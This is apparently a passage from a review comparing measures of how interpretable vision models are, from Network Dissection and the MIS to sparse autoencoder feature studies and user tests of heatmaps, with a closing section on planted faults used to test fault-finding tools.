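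Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size. The supervised model, ViT-B, scores higher than all four foundation models on each of the three measures, and they report p < 0.001 for these differences. In the earlier version of the paper, they claimed that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models in general. That claim depended on ViT-S, which leads CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point in localizability. The narrower conclusion fits the data better, but it is based on a single supervised model. A ViT-B trained on labels with other settings might score several points higher or lower.

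The differences in plausibility look tiny because the scale is narrow. ViT-S's descriptions score 0.084 above the chance level of 0.19, and SigLIP's score 0.063 above it, about three quarters as much.

Colin and colleagues report Pearson correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between the three measures, which depend on the sizes of the gaps between models' scores. The rank correlations, computed from the table, vary more. With six models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient simplifies to $1 - \sum d^2/35$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on two measures.

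| Measures compared | Sum of squared rank differences | Rank correlation | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability and plausibility | 4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Localizability and agreement | 6 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Plausibility and agreement | 12 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

All three measures rank the two supervised models in the top two places, which alone produces a fairly high correlation. If two measures agreed on that split but otherwise ordered the models at random, their expected rank correlation would be 0.69. The correlation between plausibility and agreement is slightly lower, at 0.66. Among the four foundation models alone, the rank correlation is 0.8 between localizability and plausibility, 0.4 between localizability and agreement, and 0 between plausibility and agreement. CLIP, for example, ranks first of the four in plausibility but third in agreement.

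Colin and colleagues argue that the two tasks differ in nearly every respect, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, and that one task may be enough in future studies. But both tasks use the same features and show people the same photographs and heatmaps, so misleading heatmaps will probably lead people both to click in the wrong place and to write the wrong description. The results support using one task to detect a large gap, such as the one between ViT-B and SigLIP, but not to order the foundation models.

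### Other heatmaps, other dictionaries, other judges

The click scores are only as accurate as the heatmaps used to compute them, so the researchers scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from HSIC, which also hides parts of an image but measures the statistical dependence between what is visible and how strongly the model responds. In a separate check, they trained a second sparse autoencoder for each model from a different random seed and kept only the features with a counterpart in the second dictionary, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

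| Model | Localizability with RISE | Localizability with HSIC | Localizability of recurring features, with RISE | Share of features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 80.4% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 | 64.6% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 50.1% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 83.7% |

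With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-S drops from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, and DINOv2 moves ahead of SigLIP. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.714, which isn't significant with six models. ViT-B stays first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4. Colin and colleagues describe the broad order as preserved, which is true of first place and roughly true of the bottom two. However, the loss from changing heatmaps ranges from 6.1 points for DINOv2 to 13.6 for SigLIP, a wider spread than ViT-B's original lead.

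The two kinds of heatmap mostly agree on where a feature is strongest. When the researchers treated the hottest point in each HSIC heatmap as a click and scored it with RISE, the median ranged from 0.889 to 0.949 across the models. They take this as evidence that the heatmaps are sound. A participant who always clicked on HSIC's hottest point would therefore get about 0.9, which suggests a realistic upper limit for human scores. ViT-B's 0.86 is already close to that, so a clearer future model may not be able to score much higher on this task.

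Keeping only the recurring features changes less. CLIP and DINOv3 swap places, which is unsurprising because they started 0.1 points apart, and CLIP's lead over SigLIP falls from 8.3 points to 2.1. This check removes features that might be accidents of one training run, but it reuses the same clicks. People never saw the second dictionary's features, so the check doesn't show how the models would have scored with that dictionary. Recurring features aren't necessarily ones that people can locate, since DINOv2 has the largest share of them and the lowest localizability.

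The plausibility ranking is more robust. CLIP is one of the six models and is also used to score the descriptions, which could favor its own features, so Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models trained on images and text. The two supervised models always took the first two places, and SigLIP always came last, even when it was used for the scoring. CLIP's place is less certain, since it came third or tied for third with five of the other scoring models but fifth with BLIP. Changing the size of the squares didn't affect the order, and using whole photographs only made the two supervised models swap places.

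### What tracked the scores

The researchers also looked for properties that could explain why some models score higher. One was locality, the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it on a scale from 0 to 1 by applying a formula to the pixels of a heatmap. They had used the same formula in 2024 to measure how closely a feature lines up with a single unit. A feature that responds equally in 25 of 100 pixels and nowhere else has a locality of 0.56, and one that responds equally in only 4 has a locality of 0.89. Locality doesn't depend on whether those pixels are next to each other.

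The paper measures similarity to human judgments with odd-one-out questions, in which people choose the image least like the other two. Coarse questions compare very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine ones might compare two species of butterfly. A model agrees with people if its activations lead to the same choices. The table lists the paper's correlations across the six models.

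| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of the heatmaps | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity judgments (THINGS dataset) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity judgments (Levels dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity judgments (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
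| Grouping the patches of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

The paper calls all of these Spearman correlations, but several can't be and are probably Pearson coefficients. With six untied ranks, Spearman coefficients can only take values in steps of 2/35, so the highest possible values are 1, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83 and 0.77. This rules out 0.84, 0.85 and all three values for locality. The conference abstract labels some of the same numbers $r$, the usual symbol for Pearson's coefficient, and lists each model's accuracy and similarity scores. Calculated from those scores, the Pearson correlation between localizability and accuracy is −0.48, which matches the printed value, while the rank correlation is −0.75.

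For the THINGS dataset, the rank correlations are 0.77 with localizability, 0.77 with plausibility and 0.31 with agreement. The paper gives 0.85 for agreement, but even Pearson's coefficient is only 0.58. The paper's values for agreement are identical to those for plausibility on both coarse datasets, so they may be a copying error. If so, the finding that coarse similarity tracks all three measures holds only for localizability and plausibility.

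Six models are too few to establish that interpretability and task performance are largely orthogonal (unrelated), as Colin and colleagues describe them. With six data points, a Pearson correlation of −0.48 has a 95% interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes a strong trade-off. All six correlations with accuracy and segmentation are negative. The −0.77 for segmentation is nearly as strong as the 0.84 for a property they count as a predictor, but with so few models, the −0.77 falls just short of significance while the 0.84 just reaches it. The paper also tests 11 properties against three measures, and one or two of those 33 tests would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

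### Whether locality is the cause

Locality has the strongest correlations, and the proposed explanation is reasonable. People can more easily tell what the highlighted regions have in common when those regions are small. However, locality and localizability both come from RISE heatmaps. If RISE produces blurry heatmaps for a model, the model's locality will be low, and people's clicks may also score badly because the heatmaps don't show clearly where the feature responds. The two scores would then be correlated even if the features were equally clear. The squares used for plausibility are also centred on the hottest point in a RISE heatmap. Agreement is the only score that doesn't use the heatmaps, and its correlation with locality is the weakest of the three, although participants still saw the heatmaps before they wrote their descriptions.

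The researchers could separate these possibilities by computing locality from HSIC heatmaps and scoring the clicks with RISE heatmaps, or the reverse. They did try a second measure of locality, based on how well the heatmaps compress as image files, since a few solid patches compress better than scattered dots. Lower values mean more compact heatmaps, so negative correlations are expected. The measure correlates with localizability at −0.64 and with plausibility at −0.52, neither of which is significant, and with agreement at −0.88. But it also comes from RISE heatmaps, so it doesn't separate the possibilities.

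In the convolutional networks of the 2023 study, by contrast, the rank correlation between the local contrast of a unit's activation maps and its human interpretability score was only between −0.24 and 0.14. The two results don't directly contradict each other. Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within a network, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages of whole models. Zimmermann and colleagues also didn't show people where a unit responds, so participants couldn't benefit from a compact response in the same way. It would be more informative to correlate the locality of single features with their scores within each of the six models, because this would draw on hundreds of features instead of six averages.

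With six models, other properties fit the plausibility ranking just as well. The sparse autoencoders captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in the models' activations, and ranking the models by this figure almost reverses their ranking by plausibility (rank correlation −0.94). Colin and colleagues cite the reconstruction figures to rule out poor dictionaries as the reason foundation models score low, and the figures are evidence against that explanation. But something about a layer could still make it both easy to reconstruct and hard to describe. The supervised models also differ from the others in their training data and in having learned from labels, and any of these differences could produce the same order.

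Changing one model provides better evidence than comparing six. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the clicking task on DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on the human similarity judgments in NIGHTS.

| Model | Localizability | Agreement with people on NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
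| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77.0% |

Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's score by more than 15 points, to about the level of ViT-B. NIGHTS contains fine similarity judgments, the kind that didn't track the scores across the six models, so a property that doesn't predict differences between models may still matter when training changes it. Fine-tuning also made the features more local and visually simpler, and accuracy fell by seven points. Training can therefore make features much easier to locate, but the experiment doesn't show whether the similarity judgments, the greater locality or the simpler features caused the improvement.

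This study's analysis also adjusts for differences between participants and between images. With that adjustment, the 6.9-point gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 wasn't significant. The six-model study reported p < 0.001 for ViT-B's slightly smaller lead over CLIP and DINOv3, but its tests didn't make this adjustment, so those p-values are probably too low.

### Confidence without understanding

People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68, yet DINOv2 ranks last in localizability and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Across the six models, confidence has a rank correlation of 0.26 with plausibility and −0.20 with agreement. (Colin and colleagues report 0.34 and 0.30, which may refer to single features.) Most of the mismatch comes from DINOv2, since the rank correlation between confidence and plausibility is 0.7 among the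 other five models.

In the 2023 study, confident answers were correct more often than hesitant ones for almost every model when the examples were photographs. Both findings can be true, because people may know which of their answers about a model are better and still overrate how well they understand the model as a whole. Average confidence in the 2026 study ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 on a scale of 1 to 5, so DINOv2's lead was small. But if people could tell how little they understood DINOv2, they should have been less confident about it than about the other models.

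One possible explanation is that the photographs for a DINOv2 feature look alike, so people can easily name what they show, even though the feature responds to something else in them or to the scene as a whole. If so, a study that asked people only how clear the examples seemed could have ranked DINOv2 first.

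## Whether different measures put models in the same order

Most researchers score their own set of models with their own measure. If two rankings differ, the cause may be the measures or the models, and researchers can only tell which by applying both measures to the same models. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) compared rankings of the same five convolutional networks, using Network Dissection's published ranking, people's preferences and their own measure, the consensus score.

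### Scoring a model by how typical its explanations are

The consensus score is based on heatmaps of which parts of an image matter to a model's decision, not on units. Li and colleagues produced the heatmaps with two methods, LIME and SmoothGrad. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and hides random sets of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible, and takes each superpixel's weight as its importance. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image with slight random noise, computes how sensitive the output is to each pixel in each copy, and averages the results.

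Let $L_{ik}$ be the importance that LIME gives superpixel $k$ in model $i$, and $\lVert L_i \rVert$ the length of that model's list of importances. The consensus of $m$ models for the superpixel is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_{ik}^2}{\lVert L_i \rVert}$$

A model's score for the image is the cosine similarity between its list and the consensus, and its overall score is the average over all images. For SmoothGrad, Li and colleagues rescale each heatmap from 0 to 1, average the heatmaps, and use a similarity function that falls as the distance between two heatmaps grows.

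Here are three invented models that look at a photograph of a bird on a branch.

| | Bird | Branch | Sky | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Consensus | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.21 | – |

Model B relies only on the bird, so its decision is probably the easiest to follow. Model A scores higher than B because A and C both use the branch. The score therefore measures how typical a model's explanations are. Li and colleagues don't claim that it measures interpretability and call its match with interpretability rankings "coincidental".

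### Five models, four orders

In the user study, people saw two models' heatmaps for the same image, without the models' names, and chose the one that better showed how the model reached its prediction. The preferred model got three points and the other got none. If the person rated them equal, each got one point. Three people judged each pair.

| Measure | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
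|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (rank) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| User study (points) | 1.715 | 1.625 | 1.585 | 1.170 | 0.840 |
| Consensus score, LIME | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.594 |
| Consensus score, SmoothGrad | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

The user study and both versions of the consensus score rank the five models in the same order. Network Dissection swaps the top two, which have nearly equal consensus scores. Its rank correlation with the other measures is 0.9, which isn't statistically significant with five models.

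Even the perfect agreement between the other three means little, because many unrelated properties would put these five networks in almost the same order. One is publication year, which from newest to oldest gives DenseNet (2016), ResNet (2015), VGG and GoogLeNet (both 2014), and AlexNet (2012). Another candidate is accuracy, which is highest for DenseNet-161 and lowest for AlexNet. Any measure that improved as the field progressed would appear to agree with the rest.

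The user study also isn't independent of the consensus score, because people judged the same kind of heatmap that Li and colleagues used to compute it. Participants chose the explanation they preferred and never had to predict anything about the model. They may have preferred heatmaps that cover the main object, which the consensus score also favours. For 85 models that classify birds, the score correlates at 0.89 (LIME) or 0.91 (SmoothGrad) with how well a model's heatmaps match the bird's true outline. A model that relies on the background would score poorly in both the user study and the consensus score, even if its heatmaps showed this clearly.

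### GoogLeNet near the bottom or at the top

The measures disagree most clearly about GoogLeNet. Bau and colleagues rank it below ResNet and VGG by the number of unique detectors, and it comes fourth of five in every row of the table above. But in the forced-choice task, none of the nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested scored higher than GoogLeNet, and it has the highest average MIS of all 835 models. People's answers contribute to both the low and the high rankings, so the disagreement isn't simply between people and programs.

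Network Dissection scored ResNet-152, while people took the forced-choice task with ResNet-50, but this difference is unlikely to explain why the measures order ResNet and GoogLeNet differently. GoogLeNet has a higher MIS than every ResNet among the 835 models. On the consensus score, ResNet-50 (0.858) and ResNet-152 (0.846) are both well ahead of GoogLeNet (0.734).

The choice of layers could matter more. Network Dissection's ranking uses only the last convolutional layer, while the other two measures average over many layers. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that a layer's position predicts little about how well people understand its units, except in the two CLIP models. If this also holds for the last convolutional layer, restricting the forced-choice task to that layer wouldn't move ResNet-50 far ahead of GoogLeNet. This would be easy to test with the MIS by averaging only the units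 in each network's last convolutional layer.

The rankings more likely differ because Network Dissection counts concepts while the other two measures average over units. GoogLeNet's last convolutional stage has 1,024 units and ResNet-152's has 2,048. A wide layer can cover more concepts even if a smaller share of its units is clear, so it can rank above a narrow layer by count but below it by average.

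But width can't be the whole explanation. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first, not GoogLeNet. The division favours narrow layers, and VGG-16's last layer has 512 units, half as many as GoogLeNet's.

The measures also depend on different properties of a unit. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. A person in the forced-choice task could recognise the shared look and answer correctly without having a word for it, whereas a unit's Network Dissection score depends only on overlap with a listed concept. Colin and colleagues object more generally that Network Dissection equates matching a concept with being understandable. If GoogLeNet has many units with a clear look but no matching word in Broden, it would do better in the forced-choice task than in Network Dissection's count.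 One unit can't show how common such units are, and ResNet could have many of them too.

None of this explains GoogLeNet's low consensus score, which depends on the other models included in the consensus, not on units or layers. By my count of the names in Li and colleagues' list, 34 of the 81 ImageNet models are ResNets or close relatives (ResNeXt and Res2Net), and only one is a GoogLeNet.

Each ResNet therefore has many similar models in the committee voting for explanations like its own. Li and colleagues varied the committee and found stable scores, with an average correlation of 0.96. But they scored only 16 ResNets and kept all 16 in every committee, so the test doesn't show how GoogLeNet would score with a committee of other kinds of models.

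A researcher could separate these causes by scoring the last layer of one trained GoogLeNet and one trained ResNet with both Network Dissection and the MIS, using the same number of units from each model. None of the studies that produced the conflicting orders did this.

### The same pair in newer models

In a second comparison across studies, the measures put ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on labels, and its CLIP version in the same order. The supervised ViT-B has the higher MIS, and in Colin and colleagues' study it also scores higher on localizability (86.0 to 79.7), plausibility and agreement. The matching order is more informative because the two studies used different patch sizes, and one scored units while the other scored sparse autoencoder features.

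This doesn't extend to CLIP training in general. Among the nine models that people tested, the CLIP ResNet-50 has a higher MIS than the ordinary ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues tested no convolutional networks with their two tasks, so their results can't confirm or contradict that order.

### Consistency of concepts

Two newer measures could in principle rank models, although neither was designed for that. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the C²-score to compare methods for finding concepts inside a network. A "concept" here is a feature that the method has learned, whether or not it has a name. The score measures whether the feature responds to similar things in different images.

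For each image, the method takes DINOv2's description of every pixel and averages these descriptions, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the feature's activation. The result, $E_k(I)$, is a list of numbers describing what feature $k$ responds to in image $I$. The consistency of the feature is

$$\sum_{I \ne J} S_{k,I}\,S_{k,J}\cos\big(E_k(I), E_k(J)\big)$$

where $S_{k,I}$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on image $I$. The C²-score is the average consistency of all features minus that of a random feature, which highlights arbitrary regions.

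The subtraction matters because some methods learn separate features for each class. All the images for such a feature show the same kind of object, so even random regions look alike. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured a random consistency of 0.40 within single classes, compared with 0.0005 across all of ImageNet.

The formula also slightly favours features that respond to many images. Because it doesn't pair an image with itself, a feature that responds equally to ten images can score at most 0.9, even if it responds to exactly the same thing in all of them. If one image accounts for half the activation and nine others share the rest, the maximum is 0.72.

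Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the score with ratings from 38 people, who rated features from 1 to 5 for interpretability. For features in a late layer of a DenseNet-121, every person's ratings had a positive rank correlation with the score, above 0.4 for 33 people and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging evidence about single features, but the participants only rated how interpretable the features seemed. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident about DINOv2's features but were among the least successful at locating and describing them.

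The FaCT paper covers three architectures but doesn't rank them. Its results suggest that a ranking would depend heavily on which features were scored. In the last block of a ResNet-50, ordinary channels scored 0.09 and learned features scored 0.37. This network was designed to make its calculations traceable, so these scores may not apply to an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Dimensions that many models share

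*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied 162 models. Like the consensus score, its measure reflects how much a model has in common with others, but it compares how models group objects instead of which parts of an image they focus on.

They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through each model and computed how similar every pair of photographs was in the model's second-to-last layer. They then broke each model's table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more. One might have high values for animals, another for red things. Dimensions from different models can be compared directly because every model was given the same photographs.

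Next, they matched the dimensions of every two models one to one. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average similarity to its partners in the other $M-1$ models:

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \ne m}\cos^2\big(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

Here $w_{m,k}$ is the list of the dimension's values for the photographs, and $\pi(k)$ is the matched dimension in model $m'$. After correction for chance similarity, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

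Dimensions that many models share, meaning those with high universality, are much easier for people to recognise. Online participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether the photographs shared a meaning, a look, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the dimensions with low universality and 4% of those with high universality.

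This doesn't yet make average universality a measure of a model's interpretability. People rated an average of fewer than seven dimensions per model, which is too few to rank 162 models by their answers. Ignoring the dimensions that few models share would also be risky, because Mahner and colleagues found that these dimensions contribute about as much to a model's similarities as the widely shared ones.

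Universality and localizability seem to respond to the same kind of training. Mahner and colleagues found that eight of nine models became more universal after further training on human similarity judgments. Similar training raised DINOv2's localizability by more than 15 points. Both measures also tend to be higher for models that agree with people about which of three objects is the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76 for universality across 162 models and 0.84 for localizability across six.

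### Size and accuracy

The measures give different answers about whether larger or more accurate models are more interpretable. Accuracy here means accuracy on ImageNet.

| Measure | Models | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | 5 architectures | Higher in deeper networks (0.8, not significant) and, up to a point, in wider layers | Mixed: batch normalization raised accuracy but lowered the count |
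| Human interpretability score | 9 | No benefit from size | No clear relation with photographs |
| MIS | 835 | Slightly higher in a model's wider layers | Falls (−0.50) |
| Localizability | 6 | ViT-B above the smaller ViT-S | −0.48, not significant |
| Plausibility | 6 | ViT-B and ViT-S nearly tied | −0.60, not significant |
| Consensus score, LIME | 81 | Highest for ResNet-50 among the standard ResNets from 18 to 152 layers | Rises (0.81) |
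| Universality | 162 | No relation (0.08) | No relation (−0.04, for 101 models) |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the true correlation between accuracy and the human interpretability score were −0.5, as it is for the MIS, a study of nine models would produce a significant result only about one time in four. The two correlations from six models are also compatible with −0.5. The results of the forced-choice, clicking and description tasks therefore neither contradict nor confirm the downward trend in the MIS.

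Chance can't explain the differences between the three largest studies. If we treat the models as independent, the 95% intervals are about −0.55 to −0.45 for the MIS, −0.23 to 0.16 for universality, and 0.72 to 0.87 for the consensus score. Some models are related, so the true intervals are wider, but probably not wide enough to overlap.

All three results can be correct because they describe different quantities. A more accurate model may focus more reliably on the main object, which brings its heatmaps closer to the consensus. The same model may have more units that respond to combinations people find hard to recognise, which lowers its average MIS. Neither change has to affect how many of its dimensions other models share. Its concept count could also rise if it has wider layers.

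Part of the contrast between the two trends may also come from the range of models, because one study compares weak models with average ones and the other compares average models with strong ones. Li and colleagues' 81 networks include some with an accuracy of barely 50%, and much of the correlation seems to come from these. The smallest ShuffleNet has an accuracy of 50.7% and a consensus score of 0.636, while ResNet-18 has 71.5% and 0.816. Above ResNet-18's level, greater accuracy does not reliably raise the score. A 200-layer ResNet reaches 79.3% but scores only 0.790, and Li and colleagues found no positive correlation among their 16 ResNets. The most accurate of the 835 models with an MIS reach about 88%, well above any network in Li and colleagues' list. Computing both scores for the same models would show how much of the contrast comes from this difference in range.

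## Whether higher scores help people who analyse models

If two measures rank the same models differently, as they do with GoogLeNet and ResNet, it makes sense to prefer the one that better predicts what people can do with a model. A score might predict how well people recognise what a unit responds to, anticipate what the model will do with a new image, or find and fix a fault.

Recognising what a unit responds to, predicting a model's output, finding a fault and fixing it are different skills. Suppose a model tells huskies from wolves mostly by whether there is snow in the background, and one of its units responds to snow. Most people who look at the images that activate the unit will see at once that it responds to snow. To predict the label for a husky in snow, they also need to know how strongly snow affects the label compared with ears and muzzles. To find the fault, they have to notice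 that snow affects the label and realise that it shouldn't. To fix it, they have to remove the effect of snow without making the model worse at everything else.

A prediction usually depends on many units, so understanding most of a model's units may not be enough to understand the prediction. If a person understands 80% of the units and a prediction depends on five picked at random, that person understands all five only 33% of the time. Even then, they still have to work out how the model combines them. People can also learn to predict a model's output without recognising its units, by watching what it does with examples.

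### From recognising a unit to predicting its response

Even for a single unit, people who recognise what activates it can't necessarily predict how it will respond to a change in an image. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with units from nine layers of InceptionV1. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and were asked to choose the copy that activated it more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, they should choose the copy in which the head is still visible.

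The main results come from 50 people for each kind of reference image. The researchers also worked out how often simple rules would give the right answer without any reference images.

| What the answer is based on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People with synthetic images | 67% |
| People with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66% to 67% |
| People with no reference images | 60% |
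| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less variation | 63% |

Reference images therefore added only about seven points, or 15% to 18% of the largest possible gain. In the earlier forced-choice task on the same network, photographs raised accuracy from about 50% to 92%, or 84% of the largest possible gain.

The two tasks used different participants and images, so the comparison is rough. Some trials were hard because the two squares had similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better. The study compares kinds of reference image within one network, so it can't show whether people would do better with a model with a higher interpretability score. It does show that people can be good at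 recognising what activates a unit and still be poor at predicting how a change to the image will affect the unit.

### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, count a model as understood when people can predict its output. They ran three experiments with 1,150 participants in total. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Most also saw heatmaps with the first five images, but nobody saw heatmaps with the seven new ones. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap.

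The first experiment used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet ResNet-50 often confuses, and half of the predictions people saw were wrong. The table gives the average share of correct answers across the three experiments.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
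|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves but came last with the foxes, where no method significantly improved on having no heatmap. Only SmoothGrad gave a significant improvement in both of the other experiments. The rank correlation of the six methods between those two experiments is about −0.2. With only six methods, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the most useful explanation for one task to be the most useful for another. The same could be true of models, but the experiments can't show whether it is, because they rank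 heatmaps and used only one model per task.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail with the foxes because they show which parts of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that the ears matter is little help if both foxes have ears and the model relies on their shape. Features with clear meanings could supply the missing information. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball photograph that their model had labelled "volleyball", they found that features for balls, jerseys and limbs supported both labels, which makes the mistake easier to understand. But they analysed this one example themselves and didn't test whether other people could diagnose mistakes this way.

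### Judging whether the model is right

A person who relies on a model also needs to know when to distrust it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well explanations help with this in 19 studies of 50 people each. In the main task, participants saw an image and explanations for four possible labels, whose names were hidden, and chose the label they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

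These studies come closer than the others to comparing models, because three of the four explanation methods are models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches from training images. The fourth method, Grad-CAM, makes heatmaps for an ordinary convolutional network. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

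| Model | Correct answers when the model was right | Correct answers when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | – |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | – |

When the models were right, people did better with the ordinary network than with any of the three models designed to be easier to understand. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers presented the explanations. They reduced ProtoTree's explanation, which can take up to ten steps, to a choice at the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, which isn't how many such models use them. HIVE doesn't give the four models unit scores, so we can't tell whether such a score would have predicted this order.

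The results for wrong predictions matter more to someone looking for faults. When the ordinary network was wrong, people did no better than chance. In another task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72% of the ordinary network's correct predictions and 67% of its wrong ones. As with the confident but poor descriptions of DINOv2's features, people could find an explanation convincing without it helping them much to judge the prediction. Participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their results.

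### Automated metrics and human performance

Researchers often assess explanations with automated metrics instead of people, but in several studies these metrics did not predict which explanations help people. Kim and colleagues used three metrics, including IoU, to measure how closely Grad-CAM's heatmaps matched the labelled object. The closeness of the match had almost no correlation with people's confidence in a prediction and no clear relationship with the labels people chose. Colin and colleagues (2021) used a metric called Deletion, which removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and measures how far the model's class score falls. Heatmaps that scored well on Deletion were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful.

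Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared how well people and a model recognised emotions in partly hidden faces. They used three methods to rank the pixels of each face by their importance to the model. They then showed 62 people only the top 5% of pixels, followed by larger shares up to 60%, and asked whether the face looked angry or happy. For the automated metric, they gave the same images to the model. People consistently did best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. The model's results showed no clear order, and plain gradients sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano also published the result in a shorter paper, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021).

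This evidence against automated metrics is weaker than it looks because the model was poor. According to the 2019 paper, the model recognised 47% of the 45 angry faces and 67% of the 69 happy ones, about 59% overall. Always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. A ranking based on the answers of such an inaccurate model would probably be unstable with any explanation method.

The human test is also flawed because people did well when the visible pixels showed the emotion clearly, whether or not they understood why the model chose its label. When the model was wrong, people tended to give the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano see this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to copy the model's mistakes. But people with this method also chose "I don't know" much less often, so they gave more answers that could match the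 model's.

All three studies compare explanation methods, so their results don't transfer directly to the MIS. The MIS agrees closely with people, but only on recognition, so it could reproduce their forced-choice answers perfectly and still fail to predict how well they find mistakes.

### Finding planted faults

It is hard to test whether a tool helps people find faults in a model, because usually nobody knows which faults the model has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting 12 faults in an ImageNet ResNet-50. To plant one fault, they pasted a smiley emoji into a few training images, relabelled those images "bullfrog", and trained the network further. Adding the emoji to a new image then made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Other faults were triggered by a visual style, such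 as the texture of jellybeans, or by an ordinary object. A fork, for example, made the network label an image "cicada", though only 30.8% of the time. The extra training for all 12 faults lowered the network's accuracy on normal images by 2.9 points.

The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a planted patch. Most did not consistently locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. They then tested methods that create images to show what triggers a given label, by measuring how well the images helped people identify the triggers. These methods worked better but still had much room for improvement.

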